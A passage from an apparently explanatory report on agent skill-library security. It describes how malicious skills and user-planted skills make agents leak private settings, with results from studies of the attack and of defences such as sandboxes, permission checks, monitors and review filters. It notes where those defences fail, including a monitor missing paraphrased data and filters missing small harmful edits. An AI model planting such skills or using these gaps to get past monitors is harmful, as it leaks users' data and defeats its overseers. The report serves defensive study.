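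### Malicious skills from other people

In 2026, people published malicious skills in the public registry of OpenClaw, an open-source agent. Installing such a skill poses the same problem as installing a malicious program. An agent that writes all its own skills avoids this particular risk.

Malicious users can still exploit agents that make their own skills. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to set up a code project so that it sends private settings to an outside address, and to save this as the standard setup. When someone later asks only for the standard setup, the agent follows the saved skill and leaks the settings again.

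To measure this, the researchers ran 25 sequences of 21 tasks. Each sequence had nine malicious tasks, nine related but harmless ones, and finally three harmless ones in a new session. Only the skill library carried over from one task to the next. The researchers tested 21 combinations of agent and learning method, all using the model MiniMax-M2.7. All 21 combinations saved unsafe skills, 19 later retrieved one, and 15 did harm in the new session. On average, harm occurred in 13.1% of the tasks in that session.

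When harmless tasks replaced the malicious ones, the average fell to 1.5%. This suggests that ordinary work seldom produces skills that are harmful in this way. A smaller experiment in the paper, with two of the combinations, conflicts with this, because harm occurred in 16.0% of final tasks with no malicious tasks beforehand. One block of three malicious tasks raised that to 35.3%, and two more blocks raised it only to 41.3%.

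### What the defences cost

| Defence | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Blocks some legitimate work; trial runs take time | Trial runs measured, with partial success |
| Limited permissions | Someone has to decide what each skill needs | Measured in a simulation |
| Human review of changes | Reviewers' time, much of it spent on false alarms | In use; automatic filters measured, reviewers not |
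| Records of origin | Storage and upkeep | Measured only as part of a larger system |
| Version history with rollback | Keeping and testing old versions | Mostly proposed |
| Trust earned through use | Useful skills may be lost | Measured in one system |

A sandbox limits the damage a bad tool can do but doesn't fix the tool, so the faulty Norvik parser would be just as faulty inside one. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) proposes a sandbox that blocks everything a skill hasn't declared in advance. *SkillGuard* (2026) borrows Android's permission system and checks permissions whenever an agent invokes a skill. An agent that makes its own skill would presumably write the declaration too, so someone else has to decide whether to approve it.

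In *Agent Skill Security*, Badhe, Chung and Tiwari (2026) tested a monitor that enforces such limits while skills run. It stopped 200 of 250 simulated attacks, including every attempt to delete a file without a person's approval. It tracked copies of confidential data but missed all 50 cases in which the model had paraphrased the data. The simulation contained only attacks, so it doesn't show how often the monitor would interrupt legitimate work.

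A sandbox can also help find problems before a skill enters the library. *TRUSS* (Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) inspects a new skill, has an agent try it in a sandbox, and revises it if something goes wrong. Every revision goes through the whole process again. On one benchmark, TRUSS identified every tampered skill with no false alarms. Making a bad skill safe is apparently harder than recognising it. On another benchmark, with 155 cases, TRUSS's repairs reduced the share of successful attacks from 38.7% to 19.4% with GPT-5.5 and from 46.5% to 29.7% with GPT-5.4.

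### Review, records and rollback

Amazon has a person approve each new warehouse tool, and Warp uses its engineers' reactions to revise skills. No one seems to have measured how many unsafe changes such reviewers catch, and these changes may be hard to spot. Mao and colleagues had a model rate how legitimate the unsafe steps in saved skills would look to a reviewer, and the average was close to 4 out of 5 for most combinations.

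An automatic filter can reduce the number of changes that people need to read. Badhe and colleagues tested one on 100 harmless updates and 100 malicious ones. Simple rules about publishers, permissions, tools and outside software caught 80 of the malicious updates. The other 20 had altered instructions, which the filter caught by measuring how similar the old and new texts were. At its strictest setting, the filter also flagged 37 harmless updates, while a looser setting flagged five and still caught all the malicious ones. But the malicious instructions in this test differed a lot from the originals, so a small harmful edit might get through at either setting.

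Records of origin show who or what wrote a skill and what has changed since. Li recommends logging every time a skill is added, revised, merged, split or removed. If the Norvik parser turns out to be wrong, such a log would help the company find the skills that the agent later built from it, though the log wouldn't reveal the error itself.

Shao and colleagues recommend keeping a permanent log and a known safe version that an operator can restore, but they didn't test this. Rollback can't recall leaked data or correct prices that other programs have already used. It can also conflict with Badhe and colleagues' filter, which rejects any update whose version number isn't higher than the last, partly to stop an attacker from restoring an old version with a known flaw. Under that rule, an operator has to republish the old skill under a new number to restore it.

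### Trust earned through use

SafeEvolve, the defence that Mao and colleagues built, combines several of these ideas. It keeps a history of each skill, cuts out unsafe passages when the agent saves it, and ranks skills by usefulness minus risk. Each harmful outcome counts against the skills the agent retrieved for that task, and the software retires a skill after too many. A variant, SafeEvolve-UP, accepts a cut only if the skill still works on a few harmless tasks. The researchers tested both on OpenClaw with two learning methods, which gives 150 final tasks per row:

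| Defence | Harmful outcomes | Final tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.3% | 53.3% |
| The same controls, judging only usefulness | 8.0% | 72.0% |
| SafeEvolve | 4.0% | 40.7% |
| SafeEvolve without retirement | 5.3% | 60.7% |
| SafeEvolve-UP | 5.3% | 52.0% |

Controls that did not check for safety still prevented more than half of the harm and made the agent more useful. Ordinary quality control may therefore be a good first step, even for a company worried mainly about security. Retiring skills seems less worthwhile, because it prevented about two harmful outcomes in 150 tasks but lowered the completion rate by 20 points. It might do better over a longer period, since the agent retrieved unsafe skills twice as often without it.

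Success on easy cases can also make a skill seem safer than it is. An unpacking tool might handle a thousand ordinary archives correctly and still be unsafe with the first one from an unknown source. Shao and colleagues propose having a model check a tool again whenever the agent reuses it in a new setting. This could catch some cases where an agent uses a sound tool unsafely, but it would require an extra model call each time, and they haven't tested it.
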